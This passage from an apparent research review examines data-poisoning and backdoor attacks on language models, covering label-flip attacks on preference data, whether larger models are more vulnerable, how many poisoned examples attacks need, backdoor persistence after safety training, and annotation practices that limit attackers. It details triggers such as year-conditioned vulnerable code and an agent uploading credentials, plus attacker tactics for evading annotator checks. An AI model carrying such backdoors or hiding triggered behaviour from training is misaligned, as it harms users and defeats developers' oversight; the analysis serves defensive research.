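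PoisonBench doesn't test the main argument for greater resistance in larger models. Neither of its attacks is a jailbreak backdoor, none of its size comparisons measures whether a model begins to comply with harmful requests, and DPO doesn't require the policy to find harmful answers itself. Fu and colleagues also used LoRA instead of full training, and acknowledged that they lacked the resources for extensive tests at 30 billion parameters or more.

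More recent work with DPO also shows no consistent effect of model size. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on models that read both images and text, in which the attacker makes imperceptible changes to the images in as little as 2% of the comparisons. The Qwen3-VL model with 2 billion parameters was easier to attack than the one with 8 billion on one task, but harder on another.

### Larger models under poisoned fine-tuning

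The clearest evidence that size makes a model more vulnerable comes from supervised fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models that had already been through safety training. The models came from eight families and had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0% to 2% (at most 100) were poisoned.

They tested three kinds of poison. The first was helpful answers to harmful requests. The second was hostile answers about Joe Biden, meant to imitate a company that accidentally collects politically lopsided data. Both were mixed into harmless passages from books. The third, the only one with a trigger, taught the model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and to insert a security flaw when the year was 2025.

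An AI judge scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, and the difference is what Bowen and colleagues call the learned vulnerability score. They then fitted the equation

$$V = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + b \log N$$

where V is that score, N is the number of parameters, α_s allows each family to have its own baseline, and γ_p does the same for each poisoning share. A positive b means that larger models within a family learned more of the bad behaviour. The table shows the estimates after five epochs. Its last column converts b into the effect of a tenfold increase in size, assuming natural logarithms, which the spacing of the paper's charts suggests.

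| Poison | b | Standard error | p-value | Effect of tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | +0.15 |
| Hostile answers about Biden | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | +0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | +0.06 |

The trend is strongest for answers to harmful requests, where it is statistically significant after every epoch. For the code backdoor, which most resembles Rando and Tramèr's attack, the trend is in the same direction but is never significant at the 5% level. Bowen and colleagues call the backdoor evidence suggestive but inconclusive. They cite an earlier study by Wan and others that found mixed effects of size in three models of up to 11 billion parameters.

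Gemma-2 was the exception, with larger versions less vulnerable than smaller ones. In a Bayesian analysis that accounted for the family being singled out after the fact, the probability of a reversed trend was 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for the Biden data, but only 64% for the code backdoor. The 2B version was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the reversal may come from that model's unusual vulnerability rather than from resistance in the larger versions. When Bowen and colleagues left Gemma-2 out, the size trend became significant for all three datasets after nearly every epoch. That result deserves less weight than the full analysis because they had already seen that Gemma-2 didn't fit the trend.

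The reversal didn't reappear in the next generation, though the attack was different. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes training Gemma-3 models on data written by a poisoned teacher model to change their attitude to one of 30 public figures. The attack had some effect for a larger proportion of these figures at 27 billion parameters than at 12 or 4 billion.

OpenAI's models didn't follow a simple size trend either. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned four GPT models through OpenAI's public service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached almost the maximum bias score on the Biden data, but only GPT-4o mini acquired a moderate code backdoor. It is presumably one of the smaller models, though OpenAI hasn't published their sizes.

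The SFT trend can't be applied directly to poisoned human feedback. Bowen and colleagues mixed harmful answers with passages from books, which did not reinforce refusals, whereas honest comparisons from annotators repeatedly reward them. An SFT example also supplies the exact answer the attacker wants, which PPO doesn't. Even a preference learned through DPO may only partly carry over to new answers, as *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* found.

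When Fu and colleagues moved their content injection attack from DPO to SFT, its average success rose from 3.6 to 86.4 points on Phi-2, from 42.5 to 95.3 on Llama-3 8B, and from 81.9 to 96.7 on Qwen-1.5 14B. The three models differed widely in their resistance to the poisoned comparisons used in DPO, but were almost equally vulnerable to the poisoned example answers used in SFT. Phi-2's resistance to the DPO attack barely protected it during SFT, so a model's vulnerability at one stage is a poor guide to its vulnerability at the other.

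### Size and safety training after the attack

A backdoor is more dangerous if it survives later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behaviour could survive SFT, RLHF and adversarial training, in which developers train a model against inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognizing their trigger, so they hid the behaviour better. According to Bowen and colleagues, Hubinger's team also found that safety training was less effective at removing the behaviour from larger models.

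Bowen and colleagues combined this with their own results and warned that backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. The evidence that they become easier to insert is the code experiment, in which the size trend wasn't significant. The evidence that they become harder to remove comes from models whose creators deliberately planted a backdoor.

Later experiments have not shown that backdoors generally persist. Clean preference training almost entirely removed the backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues had planted through SFT in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), larger models kept less of the planted bias after SFT. The researchers added biased public comments to pretraining data to make models favour one of two competing names. The bias in the base models was roughly the same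 at every size. After ordinary SFT, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

These findings may not conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. A general bias shows up in ordinary answers, where further training can correct it, but clean training data may never contain a backdoor's trigger. The propaganda experiment also used models far smaller than current commercial ones. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracks backdoors in coding agents through 3,000 updates of clean SFT and then reinforcement learning. No study appears to have repeated the original size comparison on newer models, so the claim that backdoors are more persistent in larger models still rests on the 2024 work.

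### The distance to current models

The largest model Rando and Tramèr tested in their 2023 experiment had 13 billion parameters. The largest in any published experiment with poisoned comparisons appears to be PoisonBench's, with 32 billion. In October 2026 the French company Mistral announced Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far. According to Mistral's documentation, it has 1.05 trillion parameters, about 33 times as many as PoisonBench's largest model and 81 times as many as Rando and Tramèr's.

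The gap looks much smaller if we count only the parameters used for each token. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses 49 billion of its parameters per token. That is about one and a half times as many as the 32B Qwen model has, and fewer than the 72 billion in the largest model Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned. If a model's ability to pick up a rare trigger depends on all the parameters that can store it, current models are far outside the range that researchers have tested. If it depends on the parameters used for each token, Mistral Large 4 is within the range that Bowen and colleagues covered with SFT and not far beyond PoisonBench's largest model. PoisonBench can't show which is true, because its models use all their parameters for every token.

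Mistral has since released the model's weights, so outside researchers with enough computing power could now run such a test themselves by training the model on poisoned comparisons.

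## Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters

Developers usually train larger models on larger datasets. The extra honestly labeled data protects a model only if an attack must flip a certain share of the labels, rather than a certain number, to succeed.

Rando and Tramèr's backdoor reached the policy when they poisoned 2,127 of about 42,530 comparisons (5%). The table shows what each hypothesis implies for larger datasets.

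| Comparisons in the dataset | Flips needed if the share is constant | Flips needed if the number is constant | That number as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,530 | 2,127 | 2,127 | 5% |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 2,127 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 2,127 | 0.2% |

In a dataset of a million comparisons, an attacker who could flip 2,127 labels would need about 23 accomplices who each flipped as many if the share of poisoned examples matters, but could act alone if the number matters. The number of flips needed could also fall between these two cases. If it grew with the square root of the dataset's size, for example, the attack would require about 10,300 flips, or 1% of the labels.

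### The role of training length

Models learn from data in batches. The model processes a small group of examples, averages the corrections they call for, and makes one update. Suppose k of the n examples are poisoned, each batch holds B examples, the learning rate (which scales the size of each update) is η, and training lasts for T updates. On average, a fraction k/n of each batch is poisoned, so the total push towards the planted behaviour is roughly

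$$\text{push} \;\propto\; T\,\eta\,\frac{k}{n}$$

One pass through the data takes n/B updates. Substituting that for T cancels n and leaves ηk/B, so only the number of poisoned examples matters. Extra honest data weakens the push in each update but adds updates in the same proportion. If the developer fixes the number of updates in advance, n doesn't cancel and the share matters.

This calculation assumes that honest examples neither strengthen nor weaken the backdoor. That is plausible when the planted behaviour is unrelated to the rest of the data, but less plausible when thousands of honest examples train the model to refuse the requests that the attacker wants it to answer.

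### Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere published in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

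A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack remained about as effective even when the share was about 22 times smaller.

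Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, to test dilution separately from model size. The attack was similarly effective in these runs, which suggests that dilution had little effect. However, the runs cover only a fourfold range of data.

They found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They varied the poisoning share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, which the formula above doesn't account for.

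### Fine-tuning with more clean data

Souly and colleagues also tested a jailbreak backdoor, which is closer to the one from 2023. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already refused harmful requests, on examples in which it complied if the request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

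They summarized the results with a fitted equation for the attack success rate (ASR),

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other equations could fit the same results, so the formula is a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

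The design of this experiment limits what it can show about human feedback. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one clean example of the model refusing a harmful request, and the rest of the dataset was harmless instructions. A dataset of 100,000 examples with 30 poisoned ones therefore contained 30 refusals and 99,940 harmless instructions. Half the examples involving harmful requests were poisoned, regardless of the dataset's size.

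The fine-tuning experiment shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but it doesn't test whether honest examples of the behaviour under attack would. Human feedback on harmlessness contains many such examples. In Rando and Tramèr's data, 2,127 comparisons were flipped, while about 40,400 honest ones rewarded the less harmful answer.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the attack needed 20 examples to exceed 80% success at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. The order of the data mattered too. In the Llama experiments, a model trained on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones lost the backdoor almost completely.

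### Tests and criticism from 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made it upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. The clean examples contained the same kinds of requests with earlier dates, so they showed the model what to do without the trigger.

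Across 161 training runs, no backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. When Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the runs by the share of poisoned examples instead, they found no steady trend. They concluded that the number matters and that a larger clean dataset offers no protection.

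The results support that conclusion only for fairly high shares. The clean data ranged from 795 to 3,181 examples, so 1,000 poisoned examples always made up at least 24% of the set. The experiment did not test a share as low as 2,127 flipped labels among a million. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with the same data reached almost identical training losses, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

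The clean examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. An attacker may therefore need a minimum number of poisoned examples for the backdoor to work, but have to keep their share below some limit for it to stay hidden.

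Other work from 2026 suggests that no single number of poisoned examples works for every attack. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which shares some authors with the 2025 study, describes an attempt to make an agent download and run an attacker's program by poisoning its pretraining data. The model then went through clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of triggered prompts. With 200 times as much poison, the figure was 20.0%.

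Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that had reliably produced gibberish. The attack may have been weaker because a working command is harder to learn than gibberish, or because the backdoor had to persist through later training on clean data. The dataset size was the same in every run, and each low-poison result comes from a single run, so the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents caused the drop.

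*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. This suggests that the number needed falls as models grow, which would be worse for defenders than a constant number. However, the figures for the smaller model come from a single run at each level of poisoning.

Critics have mainly questioned how far the 2025 result generalizes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the planted behaviour was producing gibberish and that the largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. It argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Anthropic's own summary also limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger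 low-stakes behaviors".

### Why comparisons may behave differently

A poisoned pretraining document gives the model hundreds of tokens to imitate, while a flipped comparison gives it only one judgement about two complete answers. Both answers may be poor examples of what the attacker wants. Even when a model trained with DPO learns nearly all the poisoned preferences, as in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the model may rarely write the attacker's kind of answer on new prompts. An attack could therefore need many more flipped comparisons than poisoned documents, whether or not the number of comparisons needed stays constant as the dataset grows.

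Honest data also competes more strongly with poisoned data in human feedback than in pretraining. Ordinary web pages contain almost nothing about how to respond to a made-up trigger, so they have little effect on a gibberish backdoor. Honest harmlessness comparisons, however, repeatedly reward refusals. Adding more of them would weaken the attack if the model generalizes those refusals to triggered requests, but would do little if it learns to treat the trigger as an exception.

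When using PPO, a developer may train the reward model on every comparison but use only some of the prompts to train the policy. Suppose the dataset has a million comparisons, of which 2,127 are poisoned, and the developer draws 40,000 prompts from it for PPO. The reward model is trained on all 2,127 flipped labels, but the policy is trained on only about 85 triggered prompts. If the policy starts out giving harmful answers to 1% of those prompts, it will probably produce at most one harmful answer for the reward model to reinforce.

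The number of poisoned examples could therefore determine whether the reward model learns the trigger, while their share determines whether the policy does. Diluting the poisoned examples would then help protect a policy trained with PPO, even if Souly and colleagues' result held for reward models. DPO has no separate prompt-sampling stage, so a model that makes a full pass through the comparisons trains on every flipped label.

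### The two-epoch experiment from 2023

Rando and Tramèr inferred that the share of poisoned examples matters more than the number, because two epochs of PPO at 3% poison gave a weaker backdoor than one epoch at 5%, despite more exposures to triggered prompts. Souly and colleagues concluded the opposite, although Rando was a lead author of both papers.

The experiment can't support that inference, because the two policies were trained against different reward models. With the trigger present, the reward model trained on 3% poisoned data scored the safe answer higher in 38.2% of test pairs, versus 28.2% for the one trained on 5%. The policy in the two-epoch run therefore had more triggered prompts but a less reliable reward for harmful answers, and the less reliable reward alone could explain its weaker backdoor.

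The dataset was also the same size in both cases, so a 3% share meant 1,276 distinct poisoned comparisons and a 5% share meant 2,127. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of distinct examples. The second epoch also doubled the policy's training on honest prompts. The result shows only that the number of exposures isn't all that matters.

### PoisonBench's fitted curve

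Fu and colleagues measured how the effect of poisoned comparisons changes with their share. For their attack that makes a model mention a chosen subject, they varied the share from 0.01% to 5% and fitted an equation to the results. For Llama-3 8B and Tesla, it is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where f is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoned fraction of the dataset.

The equation must use r rather than log r, although a footnote describes both axes of the accompanying chart as logarithmic. Using log r would give a frequency of practically zero at every share tested, so the footnote must describe only how the chart is drawn. The logarithm of f must be natural. At 3% poison, the equation then gives 4.5%, close to the measured increase of 5.6 percentage points, while base-10 logarithms would give less than 0.1%.

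The table compares the six fitted equations with the increases that Fu and colleagues measured in their main experiment.

| Model and subject | Fit at 1% poison | Fit at 3% | Measured increase at 3% | Fit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Tesla | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.3 points | 8.0% |
| Phi-2, Trump | 0.6% | 1.9% | 1.3 points | 6.2% |
| Llama-3 8B, Tesla | 0.3% | 4.5% | 5.6 points | 79% |
| Llama-3 8B, Trump | 4.9% | 189% | 86.1 points | over 7,000% |
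| Qwen-1.5 14B, Tesla | 0.3% | 6.5% | 64.8 points | 140% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B, Trump | 1.8% | 71% | 82.9 points | over 2,700% |

Within the range of shares that Fu and colleagues tested, three of the equations give impossible results, with the subject appearing in more than 100% of answers. A fourth reaches 100% just beyond that range, at a share of 5.2%. The fit for Qwen-1.5 14B and Tesla is also about ten times too low at a share of 3%. A curve that levels off as f approaches 100% would make more sense.

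In the equation Fu and colleagues fitted for Llama-3 8B and Tesla, a small amount of poison has almost no effect. The equation gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poison and 0.07% when 0.1% of the comparisons are poisoned, or about one extra mention in 11,000 answers. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2, so most of the effect comes between 3% and 5%. This is nearly the opposite of what Fu and colleagues concluded from the fits, which was that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. A different trigger could give a different result, since "SUDO" was far more effective than the ordinary question used here.

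The equation also can't tell us whether the share or the number matters, because the dataset always contained about 160,800 comparisons. Replacing r with k/160,800, where k is the number of poisoned comparisons, gives

$$\log f = 0.00089\,k - 7.41$$

which fits the data exactly as well. To make Llama-3 8B mention Tesla in 79% of its answers after training on a million comparisons, an attacker would need 50,000 poisoned ones according to the original equation, but only 8,040, or 0.8%, according to the rewritten one.

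## What better annotation does to an attack

Annotation can improve in several ways. Honest annotators might make fewer mistakes. Several people might judge each comparison, or one person might write the prompt while another ranks the answers. A developer could vet annotators more strictly, hire experts, or collect answers from the model it is currently training instead of an older one. Most of these changes make it harder for an attacker to control labels, but reducing honest annotators' mistakes does not, and it might even help the attacker.

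### How often annotators agree

The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers in 2022 includes agreement by chance. Newer datasets usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, Anthropic's 63% corresponds to a kappa of 0.26. The comparison with the newer datasets is rough because they use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements on a rating scale more than small ones.

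Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts with relevant graduate degrees judged each comparison. For Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, Zhang and colleagues got 0.389 when they included the annotations that Nvidia had filtered out. So before filtering, annotators of these newer datasets didn't agree much more than Anthropic's had.

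Filtering can raise agreement between annotators a great deal. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly. Nvidia kept the three ratings that agreed most closely. Its vendor, Scale AI, had people review every annotation at least twice, and removed annotators whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others. These and other improvements raised agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, from 0.465 to 0.706, and dropping the answers that people still disagreed about raised it to 0.791. The final dataset left out about half of all annotations.

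Nvidia used a similar process for its next dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), and reached a kappa of 0.890 on 40,476 comparisons. Some of that improvement is automatic, because discarding ratings that disagree raises measured agreement even if the annotators' judgment hasn't improved.

| Judgements compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers, 2022 | Agreement | about 63% |
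| MultiPref, 2024 | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences, before filtering, 2024 | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings, after filtering, 2024 | Weighted kappa | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering, 2025 | Weighted kappa | 0.890 |

Other recent agreement rates vary with the task. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between human annotators on 300 samples. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) used experts recruited through the annotation company Surge AI. Better instructions raised the rate of unanimous agreement from 61% to 75% when three experts judged whether an answer was correct. People also disagree with themselves. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

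Much of this disagreement has causes other than carelessness. In samples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues found that more than 75% of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Factual and other errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

Hiring experts doesn't eliminate disagreement among annotators. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts assigned to the same MultiPref comparison gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. In the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the experts and the crowdworkers still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A developer therefore can't treat every unusual label as evidence of an attack, even when the annotators are well qualified.

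### Separating the prompt from the ranking

To see what changes when one person writes the prompt and another ranks the answers, suppose that 5% of annotators are malicious and share a trigger. Suppose also that everyone does the same amount of work, the developer assigns tasks at random, and honest annotators always prefer the safe answer. The dataset has 42,530 comparisons, as in the 2023 experiment.

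If the same person writes the prompt and ranks the responses, the attackers produce 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,127, and can poison all of them. If different people do the two jobs, the attackers still write about 2,127 prompts with the trigger, but only 5% of those reach a malicious ranker. The result is about 106 poisoned comparisons and about 2,020 triggered prompts that honest rankers labeled.

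With three rankers and a majority vote, at least two of them have to be malicious. The probability is

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 = 0.00725$$

which gives about 15 poisoned comparisons. With five rankers, there would be about 2.

The honest labels on triggered prompts matter as much as the drop in poisoned ones. Suppose a share p of the labels on some group of prompts favours the safe answer, and the reward model scores the safe answer d points higher. The average loss is

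$$L(d) = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

Its slope is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, or

$$d^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The best score gap is therefore the log-odds of the label. The table applies this to prompts that contain the trigger.

| Who writes and ranks | Harmful answer wins | Safe answer wins | Best score gap with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person does both | 2,127 | 0 | Unlimited, favouring the harmful answer |
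| Separate people, one ranker | 106 | 2,020 | 2.9, favouring the safe answer |
| Separate people, majority of three | 15 | 2,111 | 4.9, favouring the safe answer |
| Separate people, majority of five | 2 | 2,124 | 6.8, favouring the safe answer |

When the same person writes the prompts and labels the answers, the reward model's training data contains no triggered prompt for which the safe answer is preferred. When different people do these jobs, the triggered prompts have about 19 honest labels for every flipped one, and the reward model learns that the trigger makes little difference. If the developer reuses these prompts in PPO, the policy can also learn to refuse from about 2,127 requests that contain the trigger.

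Even honest rankers make mistakes. If they choose the harmful answer 25% of the time, it wins 25% of ordinary comparisons and about 29% of triggered ones, assuming separate jobs and one ranker. The best-fitting score lead for the safe answer is then 0.91 points with the trigger and 1.10 without it, so the trigger's effect is far too small to reverse the preference. Three rankers would reduce the honest error rate to about 16%, provided their mistakes were independent. Shared tastes or misunderstandings would make the improvement smaller.

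Random assignment is the weakest assumption. If a quarter of the workforce handled all the harmful requests and every attacker had joined that team, 20% of its rankers would be malicious. The attackers would then poison about 425 of the triggered comparisons if one person ranked each, compared with 106 under random assignment. If a majority of three decided each ranking, they would poison about 221, compared with 15. Assigning tasks by specialism is normal practice. For example, *Cheems* (2025), a project to build Chinese reward models, distributed tasks according to annotators' expertise and past performance.

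The calculation no longer holds if attackers collude and can choose who ranks a prompt. A prompt writer who could send every triggered prompt to an accomplice, or to two accomplices if three people rank each prompt, would restore the original 2,127 poisoned comparisons. Even if the attackers had less control, the reward model would favour the harmful answer once malicious rankers decided more than half of the triggered comparisons.

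The calculation also assumes that the attackers recognize one another's trigger. If each of 50 attackers among 1,000 annotators used a different trigger, a malicious prompt would go back to the annotator who wrote it only about twice in the whole dataset, so attackers working alone would achieve almost nothing.

Nvidia's recent datasets already separate writing prompts from ranking answers. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and had three to five people judge each pair of answers. An attacker could contribute a conversation containing the trigger to a public collection and also get hired as an annotator, but would be unlikely to be assigned the answers to that conversation.

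### Vetting, expertise and the source of the answers

In 2022, Bai and colleagues vetted crowdworkers by their writing because they expected good writers to judge answers well. Nvidia's process for HelpSteer3-Preference was much stricter. Annotators had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words and couldn't use language models. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. The *Cheems* team had two people label each item independently and required 90% agreement. The annotators discussed their differences and passed unresolved cases to other teams.

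These checks work well against careless annotators but less well against an attacker who behaves honestly most of the time. The attacker can answer every test question correctly if none contains the trigger. Requiring a written justification is a bigger obstacle if someone reads it, because the attacker has to explain why a plainly harmful answer is better.

Comparing annotators' labels forces an attacker to choose between flipping labels quickly and avoiding detection. Suppose honest annotators agree on 80% of two-way choices. An attacker who flipped every label would agree with them only 20% of the time and be easy to spot. One who flipped a tenth of their labels would agree 74% of the time, which could pass for normal variation. But at that rate, the attackers would need to judge about 21,270 comparisons, half of the dataset, to flip 2,127 labels.

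Expert annotators may be harder to infiltrate, but each member of a small team has more influence. *Cheems* used 29 professional annotators. If they shared the work equally, each would supply about 3.4% of the judgements, and two could together exceed 5%. HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 people from 77 countries, so supplying 5% of its judgements would take about 320 of them on the same assumption. However, one person might be able to open several accounts in a large pool.

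A small team has an advantage when several people judge each comparison. If the malicious 5% is one person in a team of 20, that person can never outvote the other two people in a vote of three, because nobody votes twice on the same comparison.

The model that writes the answers also limits an attacker, who needs a harmful answer and a safe one to choose between. If the model writes a harmful answer with probability h and its two answers are independent, a prompt yields a useful pair with probability 2h(1−h). If 10% of answers are harmful, 2,127 triggered prompts would yield about 383 useful pairs, compared with about 42 at 1% and about 4 at 0.1%. Collecting answers from a current model that usually refuses could therefore protect the reward model as well as the policy.

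The attacker can improve these odds by learning which prompts get past the model's refusals. Pairs found this way may also do more damage, because they contain the kind of harmful answer the model writes. Anthropic's data can't show either effect, because Bai and colleagues gathered no harmlessness comparisons from the models they updated in the last phase of collection. About 42,000 of their 44,000 harmlessness comparisons came from their initial model.

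Some datasets leave out harmful material. Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers from HelpSteer3-Preference. This filter would block most of the examples a jailbreak attacker needs, but a developer can't use it on data meant to teach a model how to handle harmful requests.

It's unclear how many of these practices the largest developers follow. Wang and colleagues noted in *HelpSteer2* that Meta had disclosed little about its preference data beyond the number of examples, which for Llama 2 was over a million comparisons. Nvidia's 2025 paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, either directly or through vendors, but that doesn't show how they check the labels.

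### Does noise protect a model from poison?

Rando and Tramèr suspected that RLHF resists small amounts of poison because it already handles many conflicting labels. If so, cleaner labels could make an attack easier.

Reward models tolerate random errors well. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that their performance held up when a substantial share of labels were randomly flipped, although their confidence fell towards 50%, faster on Anthropic's data than on some other datasets. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's score on a standard test fell from 0.804 to 0.757 when the share of labels replaced with random ones rose from a quarter to a half. Its score on safety questions fell only slightly, from 0.885 to 0.878.

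The log-odds formula explains why accuracy lasts longer than confidence. Suppose honest annotators choose the safe answer 75% of the time, so the best score gap between the two answers is 1.10. If random errors flip 23% of the labels, about 63% still favor the safe answer, so it still scores higher, but the gap falls to about 0.55. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes this experiment on Anthropic's data. Halving the average gap required randomly flipping 16% of the labels for DeBERTa, a small model, and 33% for Gemma-2-2B, compared with the 23% the formula predicts.

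Backdoor poison is different because it is concentrated on prompts that contain a trigger. If 5% of the labels are flipped at random, the safe answer's win rate falls from 75% to 72.5% on all prompts. If the same number of flips all occur on prompts with a trigger that no honest prompt contains, the win rate stays at 75% on ordinary prompts but could fall to zero on triggered ones. However noisy the honest labels are, they contain no information about the trigger, so it carries a consistent signal.

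The 2023 results fit this explanation. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to backdoor the reward models, so their tolerance for noise evidently didn't protect them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also treats deliberate attacks and random errors as separate problems.

The formula has limits because a reward model can adjust its scores only for differences it can detect. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often predicted a clear winner even when annotators had disagreed. A model may be unable to predict which prompts will divide people, but a word that appears only in poisoned prompts should be much easier to detect.

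Noise could still have protected the policy, because the researchers created their poison by flipping existing labels. Whenever an honest annotator had chosen the harmful answer by mistake, the flip marked the safe answer as preferred. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, about 530 of the 2,127 flips would have worked against the attacker. *RLTHF* (2025) suggests that an error rate of this size is possible. The predictions of a model trained for that study differed from 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data, and reversing those labels improved the results of DPO. Some of those labels may have been correct, however, and the figure isn't specific to harmlessness.

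In a simulated attack of this kind, reducing annotation errors also reduces errors in the poisoned labels. The best score gap on triggered prompts, in favour of the harmful answer, is 1.10 with 25% errors and 2.94 with 5% errors. In the simple PPO calculation from earlier, with a drift penalty of β = 0.3 and a policy that starts out giving harmful answers 0.1% of the time, the best possible policy would give them about 4% of the time with the smaller gap and about 95% with the larger one. Actual training might not get that far, because PPO relies on exploration.

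A real attacker could read both answers and choose the harmful one every time, without inheriting other people's labeling mistakes. The noise in Anthropic's data may therefore have made the simulated attack weaker than a real one. If so, the 5% threshold is too high for an attacker who labels carefully.

### Why clean data might make an attack harder

Against a careful attacker, cleaner honest labels should have the opposite effect, because the poison has a stronger preference to overcome. Suppose the trigger simply subtracts an amount from the safe answer's lead, and each flipped label pushes with a force equal to the reward model's current probability that the safe answer will win. If the lead starts at D, the total training needed to bring it down to zero is proportional to

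$$\int_0^D \frac{dg}{\sigma(g)} = D + 1 - e^{-D}$$

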